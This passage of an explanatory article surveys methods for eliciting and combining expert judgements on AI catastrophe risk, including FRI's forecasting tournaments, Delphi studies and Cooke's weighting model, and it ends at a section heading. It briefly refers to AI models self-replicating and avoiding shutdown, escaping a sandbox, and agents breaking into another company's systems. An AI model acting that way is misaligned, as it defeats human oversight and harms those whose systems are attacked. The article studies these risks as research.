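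Shared rules may make people less defensive. Someone who has agreed to a test can concede by honouring that agreement, which is less humiliating than losing an argument. Summarising the other side's view also acknowledges it, and acknowledgement made people seem more receptive in the experiments by Yeomans and colleagues. But the participants have also taken a position and must defend it to someone whose opinion they know, and in those conditions the students Tetlock studied mostly thought of reasons why they were right. No study seems to have assigned disputes at random to adversarial collaboration or ordinary debate, so nobody knows which effect is larger. Kahneman himself said in a 2022 lecture that people hardly ever change their minds in adversarial collaborations, because they quickly find reasons why an unwelcome result doesn't count.

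No experiment can show whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, so experts who disagree can only look for cruxes that will be settled sooner.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

FRI's first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions in earlier contests. The others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read the reasoning of another team. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded both accurate predictions and persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second incentive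 works well for questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody can check whether an explanation made forecasts about extinction more accurate.

The first two rows of the table come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and cover all causes combined. The rows on AI compare AI experts with superforecasters. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

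| By 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The organisers had hoped that months of discussion would bring the groups together. Instead, neither persuaded the other much, and on extinction from AI they finished a factor of eight apart. (The superforecasters' figure might have been lower still in another format, given how far Karger's "1 in X" experiment reduced the public's estimates.)

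The two groups often agreed about AI in the near future, but there were exceptions. The experts expected an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected it in 2035. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, about five years before the experts' date and ten years before the superforecasters'. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall, so their short-range records give no reason to prefer either group's estimate for 2100.

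In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander noted that the plan to reach a consensus had failed. He suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Other critics said that the teams had become less active, or that few of the experts knew machine learning well. FRI designed its next study partly to test these objections.

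### Eight weeks on one question

The second study ran in April and May 2023, and FRI published it in March 2024. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and explained their reasoning well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew AI well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them.

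The ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI counted only extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, leaves fewer than a million people or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. A permanent loss of control with most people still alive would not count, so these figures aren't directly comparable with ESPAI's.

FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours in total, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Participants argued on an online forum and met someone from the other group for a video call every two weeks, usually with a moderator. On each call, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The sceptics also read an essay series on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Moderators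 stepped in a few times when the discussion became combative.

| | Concerned, before | Concerned, after | Sceptics, before | Sceptics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 20% | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Mean | 28.4% | 23.8% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Highest | 65% | 55% | 3% | 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 to 19.9 points, because one concerned participant lowered their forecast from 25 to 20 per cent. The median of 11 people is the sixth person's answer, and this participant was in the middle both times. They lowered their forecast because others had begun to take the risk more seriously than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians and the public were starting to react. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three gave reasons of this kind. Only one clearly credited the project's discussions, which had made a takeover without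 extinction seem more likely.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one corrected a typing error and one changed nothing. One of the five realised that events in the next seven years had perhaps a 50 per cent chance of changing their forecast, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. Since a forecast should already include any rise the forecaster expects, this sceptic multiplied the estimate by ten. The sceptic later multiplied it by ten again, to only one in a million, and admitted that there was very little logic behind the second change.

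### How to score a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI asked for quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. To compare the cruxes, it needed a score that reflects both how much an event would change people's estimates and how likely the event is.

Suppose two experts, A and B, disagree about the chance of catastrophe. A puts it at 20 per cent and B at 1 per cent. They then consider an event that might happen by 2030, which A gives a 40 per cent chance and B gives a 10 per cent chance.

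| | A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| If the event happens | 35% | 5.5% | 29.5 |
| If it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 |

The numbers are consistent, since the weighted average of each person's two later estimates equals their present one. For A, 0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 10 = 20, and for B, 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.

To find the expected gap, someone has to choose a probability for the event. Halfway between A and B is 25 per cent, which gives

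0.25 × 29.5 + 0.75 × 9.5 = 14.5.

Learning whether the event happens therefore removes 4.5 of the 19 points on average, although the gap would grow if it did happen.

The gap narrows because A and B disagree about how likely the event is. A expects B's estimate to rise to 2.5 per cent on average, and B expects A's to fall to 12.5 per cent, but neither expects their own to change on average. If they agreed on the event's probability, the expected gap would stay at 19 points however dramatic the event, provided A remained the more worried of the two.

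Unlike this simple version, FRI's method combines the two probabilities by taking the geometric mean of their odds. A's odds are 2 to 3 and B's are 1 to 9, so the combined odds are √(2/3 × 1/9) ≈ 0.27, or a probability of 21.4 per cent. The expected gap is then 13.8 points instead of 14.5.

FRI also doesn't measure disagreement in percentage points. It asks how much each person would gain, under a logarithmic scoring rule, by adopting the other's estimate if the other were right. Adding the two gains for estimates *p* and *q* gives

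(*p* − *q*) × (log odds of *p* − log odds of *q*).

A change from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent counts for much more on this scale than one from 15 to 15.1 per cent, which makes sense if doubling a tiny risk matters. FRI calls the expected reduction in disagreement the "value of discrimination". In the example it is 39 per cent of the original disagreement, compared with 24 per cent in the simple version, so the share of a disagreement that a crux is said to "explain" depends heavily on the scale.

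A second score, the value of information, measures how much one person expects to learn from a crux. FRI compares it with the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The event in the example has about 9 per cent of that value for A and about 11 per cent for B.

### The best crux they found

The best real crux had much less effect. It was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that the best models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The median concerned participant gave this conclusion a 25 per cent chance and the median sceptic 1 per cent. The median sceptic's risk estimate would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent if it happened, and the median concerned participant's would fall from 25 to about 23 per cent if it didn't.

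FRI scored every pairing of a sceptic with a concerned participant. The middle pair on this question were "Blake", a sceptic at 0.2 per cent, and "Yael", at 22.9. Blake gave the event a 15 per cent chance and Yael 31.5. The crux removed 5.35 per cent of their disagreement, which Rosenberg and colleagues present as 1.22 of the 22.7 points between them. That figure applies a percentage from the logarithmic scale to a gap in ordinary points. If one weights the ordinary gaps directly, the reduction is about 1.0 point. (Readers can recalculate the scores from Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the forecasts and the code.)

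The same question removed 23 per cent of the disagreement between "Flint" and "Riley". Flint gave the event a 1 per cent chance, and Riley gave it 55 per cent.

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to this crux but doesn't settle it. The agents' attack on another company's systems is alarming, but the question requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. Participants might now argue over whether the incident comes close enough, though a precise question should prevent that argument.

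Some questions would push the groups further apart. The most divisive was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. Riley's estimate would fall from 30 to 15 per cent if they did and rise to 33.8 per cent if they didn't. The estimate of "Claire", a sceptic, would stay the same either way. Both thought the researchers were unlikely to change their minds, so the expected result was a wider gap.

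### Why did so few people move?

The study makes it much less plausible that the sceptics disagreed because they hadn't heard the arguments or had too little time to think about them. They spent a median of 80 hours on the project, which included reading recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and sessions with experts on AI risk, and their median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points. The concerned participants put in less time and had no comparable reading list, so the study was a weaker test of whether they had heard enough from the sceptics.

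Misunderstanding also seems unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. In a survey afterwards, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched the arguments the other side gave for itself. But a few participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them, and repeating an argument is a fairly low standard of understanding, since a student can summarise a proof without seeing why it works.

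Defensiveness is harder to rule out. FRI sorted people into two named camps by opinion and asked them to argue for eight weeks, which might have strengthened their loyalty to their side. Yet 15 of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for reasons other than a typing error. All six changes in the concerned group were towards the sceptics, while four sceptics moved away from the concerned group. If people had mainly been defending their camp, fewer would probably have moved towards the other side. Six concerned participants were satisfied with the other group and three were dissatisfied, while seven sceptics were satisfied and one was dissatisfied. FRI had no comparison group that worked without camps or debate, so it can't show how much the format mattered.

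The participants expected different things to happen by 2030, but knowing the outcome of any one question would remove only about 5 to 10 per cent of a typical disagreement. There is a mathematical reason for this. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed their present one. Several surprises together might have a large effect, but FRI didn't ask about combinations. Participants also disagreed within each group about what an event would mean. If world economic growth exceeded 15 per cent in some year before 2070, ten would become more worried, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their estimate. Some saw such growth as a sign that people can control powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous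 AI was near.

The timing of harm explains more of the disagreement. FRI asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being.

| When one of the bad outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

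The two groups' forecasts hardly differed over a thousand years. They also agreed that AI will probably surpass people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100 (88 per cent for the concerned group, 90 for the sceptics). But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. When FRI asked for a year, the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long delay while companies adopt AI, robots catch up and people deal with problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal technology" argument rests on a similar delay.

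Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the table also uses a broader definition of harm, and broad categories make agreement easier. For example, a commenter on the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave extremely bad outcomes about the same probability as the concerned group did, but thought extinction perhaps five times less likely. Definitions don't explain all of the disagreement either, because when FRI asked whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity before 2100, the two groups' medians were 32 and 1 per cent.

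The remaining difference is in how people reason about unprecedented events. "Teshi", one of the concerned participants, described the sceptics' approach as "default-success". The sceptics listed the steps that must all go wrong before humanity dies out and multiplied their probabilities, while the concerned group listed the steps that must all go right for humanity to survive. With five independent steps at 50 per cent each, the sceptics' method gives an extinction risk of 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent, and the concerned group's method gives the same figure as the chance of survival. The groups disagreed about which outcome to treat as the default, and more arguments about AI don't settle that disagreement.

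The participants also didn't trust each other's judgement very much. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people who start from the same probabilities, update by Bayes' rule and fully know each other's estimates must end up with the same estimate. These participants had known each other's estimates for weeks and still disagreed widely, so they must have started from different probabilities or doubted each other's reasoning. The crux scores suggest that they at least doubted each other's reasoning. Among questions resolving by 2030, the most informative one for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried, but the median sceptic would learn nothing if they did.

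Rosenberg and colleagues add that a discussion supplies little new evidence about what AI will do, so there may have been little for either side to learn. This makes the lack of movement less discouraging. Most sceptics said they would take seriously a real demonstration of dangerous abilities, which a debate can't provide.

The study has narrow limits, though. It had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, and most of the sceptics were skilled generalists and not AI researchers. LeCun has technical reasons for thinking that language models lead nowhere dangerous, and a superforecaster who distrusts long chains of argument may react to the other side quite differently. People with moderate views, whom FRI excluded, might also be easier to move. FRI's forecasts were shaky in places too. On one question about AI killing growing numbers of people, ten minutes' thought led the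 concerned group to treat the event as a sign of much greater danger, but after an hour's thought the median participant treated it as reassuring. (A journal version of the study appeared as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025). FRI now also follows expert opinion over time through its LEAP panel.)

### Mapping a disagreement without settling it

Some researchers have only tried to identify where experts disagree, which takes less time and doesn't require anyone to concede. For a paper published in 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts about the limits of deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. She wanted to know why some expected deep learning to lead to human-level intelligence and others didn't. Her interviewees named 40 limitations, and she traced their disagreement to five open scientific questions.

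The questions were whether such systems can form abstract concepts, whether they can generalise beyond their training data, whether they can build models that explain causes, whether planning can emerge without anyone designing it in, and whether a system has to act on the world to learn how it works. An optimist and a pessimist could disagree about whether the same failure is a temporary weakness or a permanent barrier. These questions are better starting points for a conversation with someone like LeCun than a question about extinction, because experiments can help answer them. The evidence on planning, for example, has changed a lot since Cremer did her interviews. Her sample was too small to show how common each view was, and experts who agreed on all five questions could still disagree about what a capable system would do.

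In 2019, AI Impacts interviewed several people who had thought hard about AI risk and considered it fairly likely that things would go well by default. They included Paul Christiano, the safety researcher Rohin Shah and the economist Robin Hanson. A common reason was that AI would probably improve gradually, so developers would notice problems in weaker systems and have strong incentives to fix them. Hanson also expected very capable AI to be further away than many in the field did.

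Shah thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would be safe without extra effort by people who focus on the long-term future. The remaining 10 per cent is roughly the median in ESPAI's 2024 survey, whose results newspapers reported as alarming. Whether someone with that estimate counts as an optimist depends on whom they are compared with. Christiano's case also shows how quickly a record of experts' views goes out of date. By September 2026 he was giving a 15 per cent chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years. Anyone using the 2019 interviews now would have to ask him which of his reasons for optimism had failed.

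A team can map a disagreement without doing new interviews. *Why They Disagree* uses conversations from the Lex Fridman podcast and sorts the premises of AI "doomers" and "boomers" into definitions, facts, causes and morals. This takes less work than interviewing, and the results don't depend on which experts accept the team's invitation. But the team can't ask follow-up questions, and podcast guests are speaking to an audience.

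### A joint text by two camps

In late 2025 two groups with very different forecasts published a list of what they agree on. One group, which included Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, had written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, become superintelligent within a few years and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone. The other group, Narayanan and Kapoor, had written "AI as Normal Technology".

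Both groups agreed that AI will matter at least as much as the internet, that nobody has yet solved alignment, and that people should not hand important decisions or critical systems to AI. They wanted AI companies to be more transparent and governments to have enough expertise to follow what the companies are doing. They also thought it would be bad if one company secretly and rapidly accelerated its AI research, and that governments should watch for this.

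They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until much stronger AI exists, and that if something far more capable than people arrived soon, it would not. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen soon, while the "AI 2027" group takes the possibility very seriously. As with FRI's participants, much of their dispute is about when a superintelligent system could exist and how quickly it would spread, rather than what it would do to the world.

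The authors were all willing to write a text together, which probably made them easier to reconcile than LeCun and Hinton would be. Neither side had to give up a forecast. The list consists mostly of statements rather than probabilities, so nobody can score it as FRI scored its cruxes. The two groups could start by choosing a few events they do or don't expect by 2028 and publishing how likely each side thinks they are.

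## Formal methods for eliciting and combining judgements

If the two groups published their probabilities, someone would soon want to combine them into one number. Engineers, ecologists and health agencies have needed such numbers for decades, on subjects such as dam failures and invasive species, and have developed procedures for getting them from experts who disagree. The four best-known procedures all start with experts making their estimates privately, which the accountability experiments suggest is wise, but differ in what happens next.

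| Procedure | Contact between experts | Final estimate | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous written feedback | Private | Usually a median or mean |
| IDEA | Moderated discussion | Private | Usually a mean with equal weights |
| SHELF | Moderated discussion | Agreed in the room | One distribution for the whole group |
| Cooke's classical model | Little or none | Private | Weights based on test questions |

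### Delphi

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the early 1950s. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American munitions output by a set amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds of questionnaires and feedback, the answers ranged from 167 to 360.

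In a Delphi study, each expert answers privately and gives reasons. The organisers then show everyone the spread of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts can revise their answers. This usually happens two or three times. Since nobody knows who said what, a famous professor's answer counts no more than anyone else's, and people can change their minds without embarrassment. But the experts can't question each other directly.

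Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi's accuracy. Delphi groups did better than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve studies, worse in two and about equally well in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. An earlier review by Fred Woudenberg was less favourable. He found that Delphi is very good at producing consensus, but suspected that much of the consensus comes from pressure to conform, since participants can see what the majority thinks.

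On AI risk, nobody can check whether a group that converged moved towards the truth or just towards the middle.

### A Delphi study of 24 AI risks

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a Delphi study to survey 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team ran one round a month from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Before revising their answers, participants saw histograms of the previous answers and other experts' reasons. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

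For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures. These are the average chances of a catastrophe for four of the risks:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Pragmatic measures |
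|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are far higher than most estimates of extinction risk, but the threshold for a catastrophe was far lower, and massive damage to rights or democracy could also meet it. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. A reader discussing Slattery (2026), *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* asked how much the answers would change if the questions covered all causes instead of only AI. If they barely changed, respondents might be blaming AI for harms that would have happened anyway.

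Anonymity and feedback can't correct for who takes part. The team invited 826 people by email, and 163 of them completed the survey. It found the other participants through public self-nomination and professional networks. The team acknowledges that people who volunteer may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists may be especially worried about their own subject.

After three rounds, the experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. The report says Delphi exposed these disagreements but did not resolve them, and it suggests adversarial collaboration as a next step.

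Journalists then misreported the results in at least two ways. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) says that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities, but the figure of about 20 per cent was an average probability, not a share of scientists. NDTV reported that the experts saw a 10 per cent chance of AI causing catastrophic harm. In fact, 18 separate risks each exceeded 10 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe can't be lower than that of the most likely one, 21.5 per cent.

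Readers also cannot work out the overall chance from the separate figures, because the categories overlap heavily. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon, for example, belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. For 18 independent risks with a 10 per cent chance each, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 per cent, but that calculation does not apply to overlapping categories. The team's press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), warned against combining the figures because of this overlap.

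### IDEA

IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Mark Burgman and other Australian researchers developed it, mainly for ecology and biosecurity. Experts first study the question alone and give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best estimate, then say how confident they are that the truth lies within that range. Starting with the extremes encourages them to consider how wrong they could be before they settle on a best estimate.

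A moderator then shows the group everyone's estimates under code names and leads a discussion. The group looks for misunderstandings, missing evidence and reasons why the extreme answers might be right, but doesn't have to agree. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the procedure in 2018 with 76 people, who predicted 14 quantities about the Great Barrier Reef. The group averages were almost always more accurate than individual participants' estimates, and the discussion improved the estimates, partly by clearing up ambiguous wording.

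IDEA would suit questions about AI risk that people interpret differently, such as those about "disempowerment". Because the second estimate is private, nobody has to concede in front of the group. But code names offer little protection to someone like Hinton, whose estimate is public and whose arguments the others would recognise. The reef predictions also concerned measurable, near-term outcomes, so their success doesn't show that discussion improves estimates of extinction. After FRI's eight-week study, which similarly combined private forecasts with discussion, the two camps still disagreed widely.

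### SHELF

The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF). Drug companies, for example, use it to plan clinical trials. The experts read a shared summary of the evidence and practise on other questions. Each then privately gives a plausible range for the unknown quantity, a median, and lower and upper quartiles. A facilitator turns each expert's answers into a probability curve and shows the curves to the group.

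After discussing their differences, the experts have to agree on one distribution. The facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after reading the evidence and hearing the discussion, so they can accept the result without adopting it as their own opinion. But they negotiate it openly, which can give a confident or senior person a lot of influence. Much depends on whether the facilitator notices when someone has stopped objecting without being convinced.

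Few studies seem to have compared SHELF's agreed distributions with what later happened. People often use SHELF because they lack good data, and that lack also makes the method hard to test.

For AI risk, the main problem with SHELF is that the group must agree on a single distribution. The two camps in FRI's study had median dates of 2045 and 2450 for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future. A smooth curve centred on 2200 would represent neither camp's view. A curve with two peaks would be more accurate, but the group would then have to agree on how much weight to give each peak, which is roughly what it disagreed about already. SHELF would work better on narrower questions, such as how long companies will take to adopt a new kind of AI.

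### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how well they do on a test, not by their reputation. Along with the questions under study, experts answer perhaps ten "seed" questions from their field, to which the organisers know or will soon know the answers. For each quantity, they give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. Reports normally list the participants without showing who gave which answers. The method has informed decisions about nuclear safety and the volcano on Montserrat.

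The percentiles divide the possible values into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, the true answers fall into them with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Call the shares that actually fall into them *s*. The difference between the two is

I(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*).

With *N* seed questions, the calibration score is

C = 1 − F(2*N* × I(*s*, *p*)),

where F is the chi-squared distribution function with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. A second score, K, measures how informative the answers are, meaning how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat one over the whole plausible range. An expert whose C is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight. Everyone else gets a weight proportional to C × K.

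Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the 5th percentile, one falls above the 95th, and the other eight are split evenly around the median, which gives C ≈ 0.83. The second expert gives narrower ranges, so two true answers fall below the 5th percentile and two above the 95th, which gives C ≈ 0.10. Even if the second expert's estimates are twice as informative, the first expert gets about 80 per cent of the weight.

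Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method on 33 professional studies, using some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on the combined score, which is the method's own definition of success. They scored higher because they produced narrower distributions, although equal weights were better calibrated on the remaining questions.

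Seed questions can't cover extinctions caused by AI, because none has happened. Organisers could use questions about benchmarks, investment or security incidents instead, but someone who predicts benchmark scores well may know little about whether people could control a superhuman system. The persuasion tournament suggests that weighting would do little to resolve disagreement anyway. Its experts and superforecasters had similar records on short-range questions, so they would probably have received similar weights, and the gap between their extinction estimates would have remained.

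### Three ways to average five estimates

Suppose five experts put the risk of catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 10 and 50 per cent. Their mean is 13.2 per cent and their median is 5 per cent. A third average is the geometric mean of odds, which FRI used to score its cruxes. Here it is the fifth root of the product of the five odds, or 0.036, which corresponds to a probability of 3.5 per cent. The table shows how changing one expert's answer affects the averages.

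| | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Lowest estimate falls to 1 in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Highest estimate rises to 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |

The mean mostly reflects the most worried expert, who contributes 10 of the 13.2 points, and it barely changes if another expert's estimate is 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000. It is the right average for someone who believes that one of the five experts is correct but has no idea which.

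The median limits the effect of a typing error or a provocative answer. But it doesn't reflect how far the other estimates are from the middle, so it would stay at 5 per cent even if the two experts with the highest estimates raised them to 100 per cent.

The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. Conveniently, it also gives the same result whether estimates are updated on the same evidence before or after they are combined. But one extremely confident sceptic can lower it a lot, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero, which is a serious weakness if some people write 0 when they mean "very unlikely".

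None of the three averages shows whether the group agrees. Five experts who all say 5 per cent have the same median as these five, whose highest estimate is 500 times the lowest. A team should therefore publish the individual answers, or at least the quartiles and the extremes, next to any average. It should also say which average it used, because the MIT study reports means and FRI's panel mostly reports medians. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, the mean answer to the general extinction question was 16.2 per cent and the median was 5 per cent.

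### When experts can't know

Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who spent decades interviewing experts about climate change and pollution, wrote in a 2014 article that elicitation should not be a cheap substitute for research and makes sense only if the experts' knowledge allows them to make predictions. He thought it reasonable to ask climate scientists about temperatures 150 years from now if they know how much the atmosphere will be heated. He was far less persuaded by questions about the size of the world economy in 150 years, because people can know a great deal about economies without being able to predict them that far ahead.

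P(doom) is a poor subject for elicitation because it depends on discoveries nobody has made yet and on how companies and governments react to them. Some of its components are much better suited to it. For example, a security researcher can reasonably estimate how often a particular model would escape a particular sandbox.

Governments have to act anyway, and without explicit estimates they will rely on unstated guesses. That is a good reason to ask researchers for estimates, but it doesn't make the estimates more reliable.

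Morgan also advised against averaging the judgements of experts who have very different models of how the world works, and preferred to check whether their disagreement affects the decision. If a precaution is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.05 per cent, all five experts in the example should support it, and the average doesn't matter. If it is worth its cost only above 3 per cent, two experts would reject it and three would support it. Publishing a mean of 13.2 per cent would then hide the disagreement policymakers most need to know about.

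### Scoring answers that nobody can check

Forecasters usually have an incentive to be careful because someone will eventually compare their forecasts with the outcomes. For forecasts of extinction by 2100, the outcome comes too late to reward anyone, so some researchers have tried scoring people's answers against those of other people.

Dražen Prelec published a method called the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn points for accurate predictions, and also for giving an answer that turns out to be more common than people predicted. The second part of the score is

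ln(actual share giving the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose 30 per cent of researchers say that the risk exceeds 10 per cent, and people had predicted 20 per cent. Those who said so receive ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41. If people had predicted that 80 per cent would give the opposite answer, the other 70 per cent receive ln(0.70/0.80) ≈ −0.13.

The Bayesian truth serum gives a bonus to answers that prove more common than the group predicted. This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A worried researcher will usually expect worry to be more common than a sceptic does, and will therefore expect the group to underestimate it. To that researcher, the honest answer seems most likely to earn the bonus. The proof assumes that the group is large, and that its members started from the same probabilities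 and differ only in what they have learned since. The second assumption probably doesn't hold for AI researchers.

In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method in a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices, with donations to charity as the reward. Among psychologists with the truth serum incentive, 1.7 per cent admitted to having falsified data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the others. The method might similarly help AI company employees admit worries, or doubts about those worries, that their colleagues wouldn't like. But it rewards only candour, so it can't correct a wrong estimate that many researchers sincerely believe.

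In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, forecasters are paid for predicting the median forecast of another skilled group. If they can't guess what the others will say, their best strategy is to think hard about the right answer and assume the others will do the same. In an experiment with questions whose answers could be checked, this produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring. It would probably work less well for p(doom), because forecasters already know roughly what each camp thinks. Someone who has found a good reason to disagree with the other group would lose money by letting it change their forecast.

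### A vote share is not a probability

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Most of its questions have checkable answers. One exception, in the first survey, presented three broad scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress in what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. Because nobody can measure objectively which scenario is closest to reality, FRI asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030.

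On average, experts predicted that 23 per cent would choose rapid progress and 28 per cent slow progress. FRI reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a predicted vote share is not a probability. A forecast that Joe Biden will get 55 per cent of the vote doesn't mean he has a 55 per cent chance of winning.

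Suppose an expert sees a 30 per cent chance that AI advances so fast that 60 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid", and otherwise expects only 5 per cent to choose it. The average share is

0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 5 = 21.5 per cent.

The expert thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that "rapid" will win, and that the most likely share is 5 per cent. The expert could reasonably read the question in a way that leads to an answer of 21.5 or 5 instead of 30.

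Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, defended the use of probabilities. He said that FRI was relying on the panel's later judgement to settle the question, which allowed it to reward accurate forecasters. This defence has some merit, because the average share of panellists who pick a scenario equals the probability that a randomly chosen panellist will pick it. But the defence works only if respondents reported an average, and that probability is still different from the one readers thought they were getting.

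By 2 December 2025, FRI had corrected its report. It now says that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario describes a lot of progress, including AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take a person eight hours. Offering it as the lowest option might raise people's expectations. Murphy replied that anyone expecting less could still choose it as the best match, and that some panellists thought it had already been achieved. FRI could test whether the choice of options raises expectations by giving half the panel a fourth option in which progress stalls.

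A later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), handled a similar question better by asking for a probability. Panellists estimated how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree, at some point before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80 per cent, though this is the probability of the panel agreeing, which is not quite the same as the probability of AGI existing.

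### What the panel said about risk in 2026

LEAP's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, asked about catastrophes in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these median expert forecasts for catastrophes related to AI:

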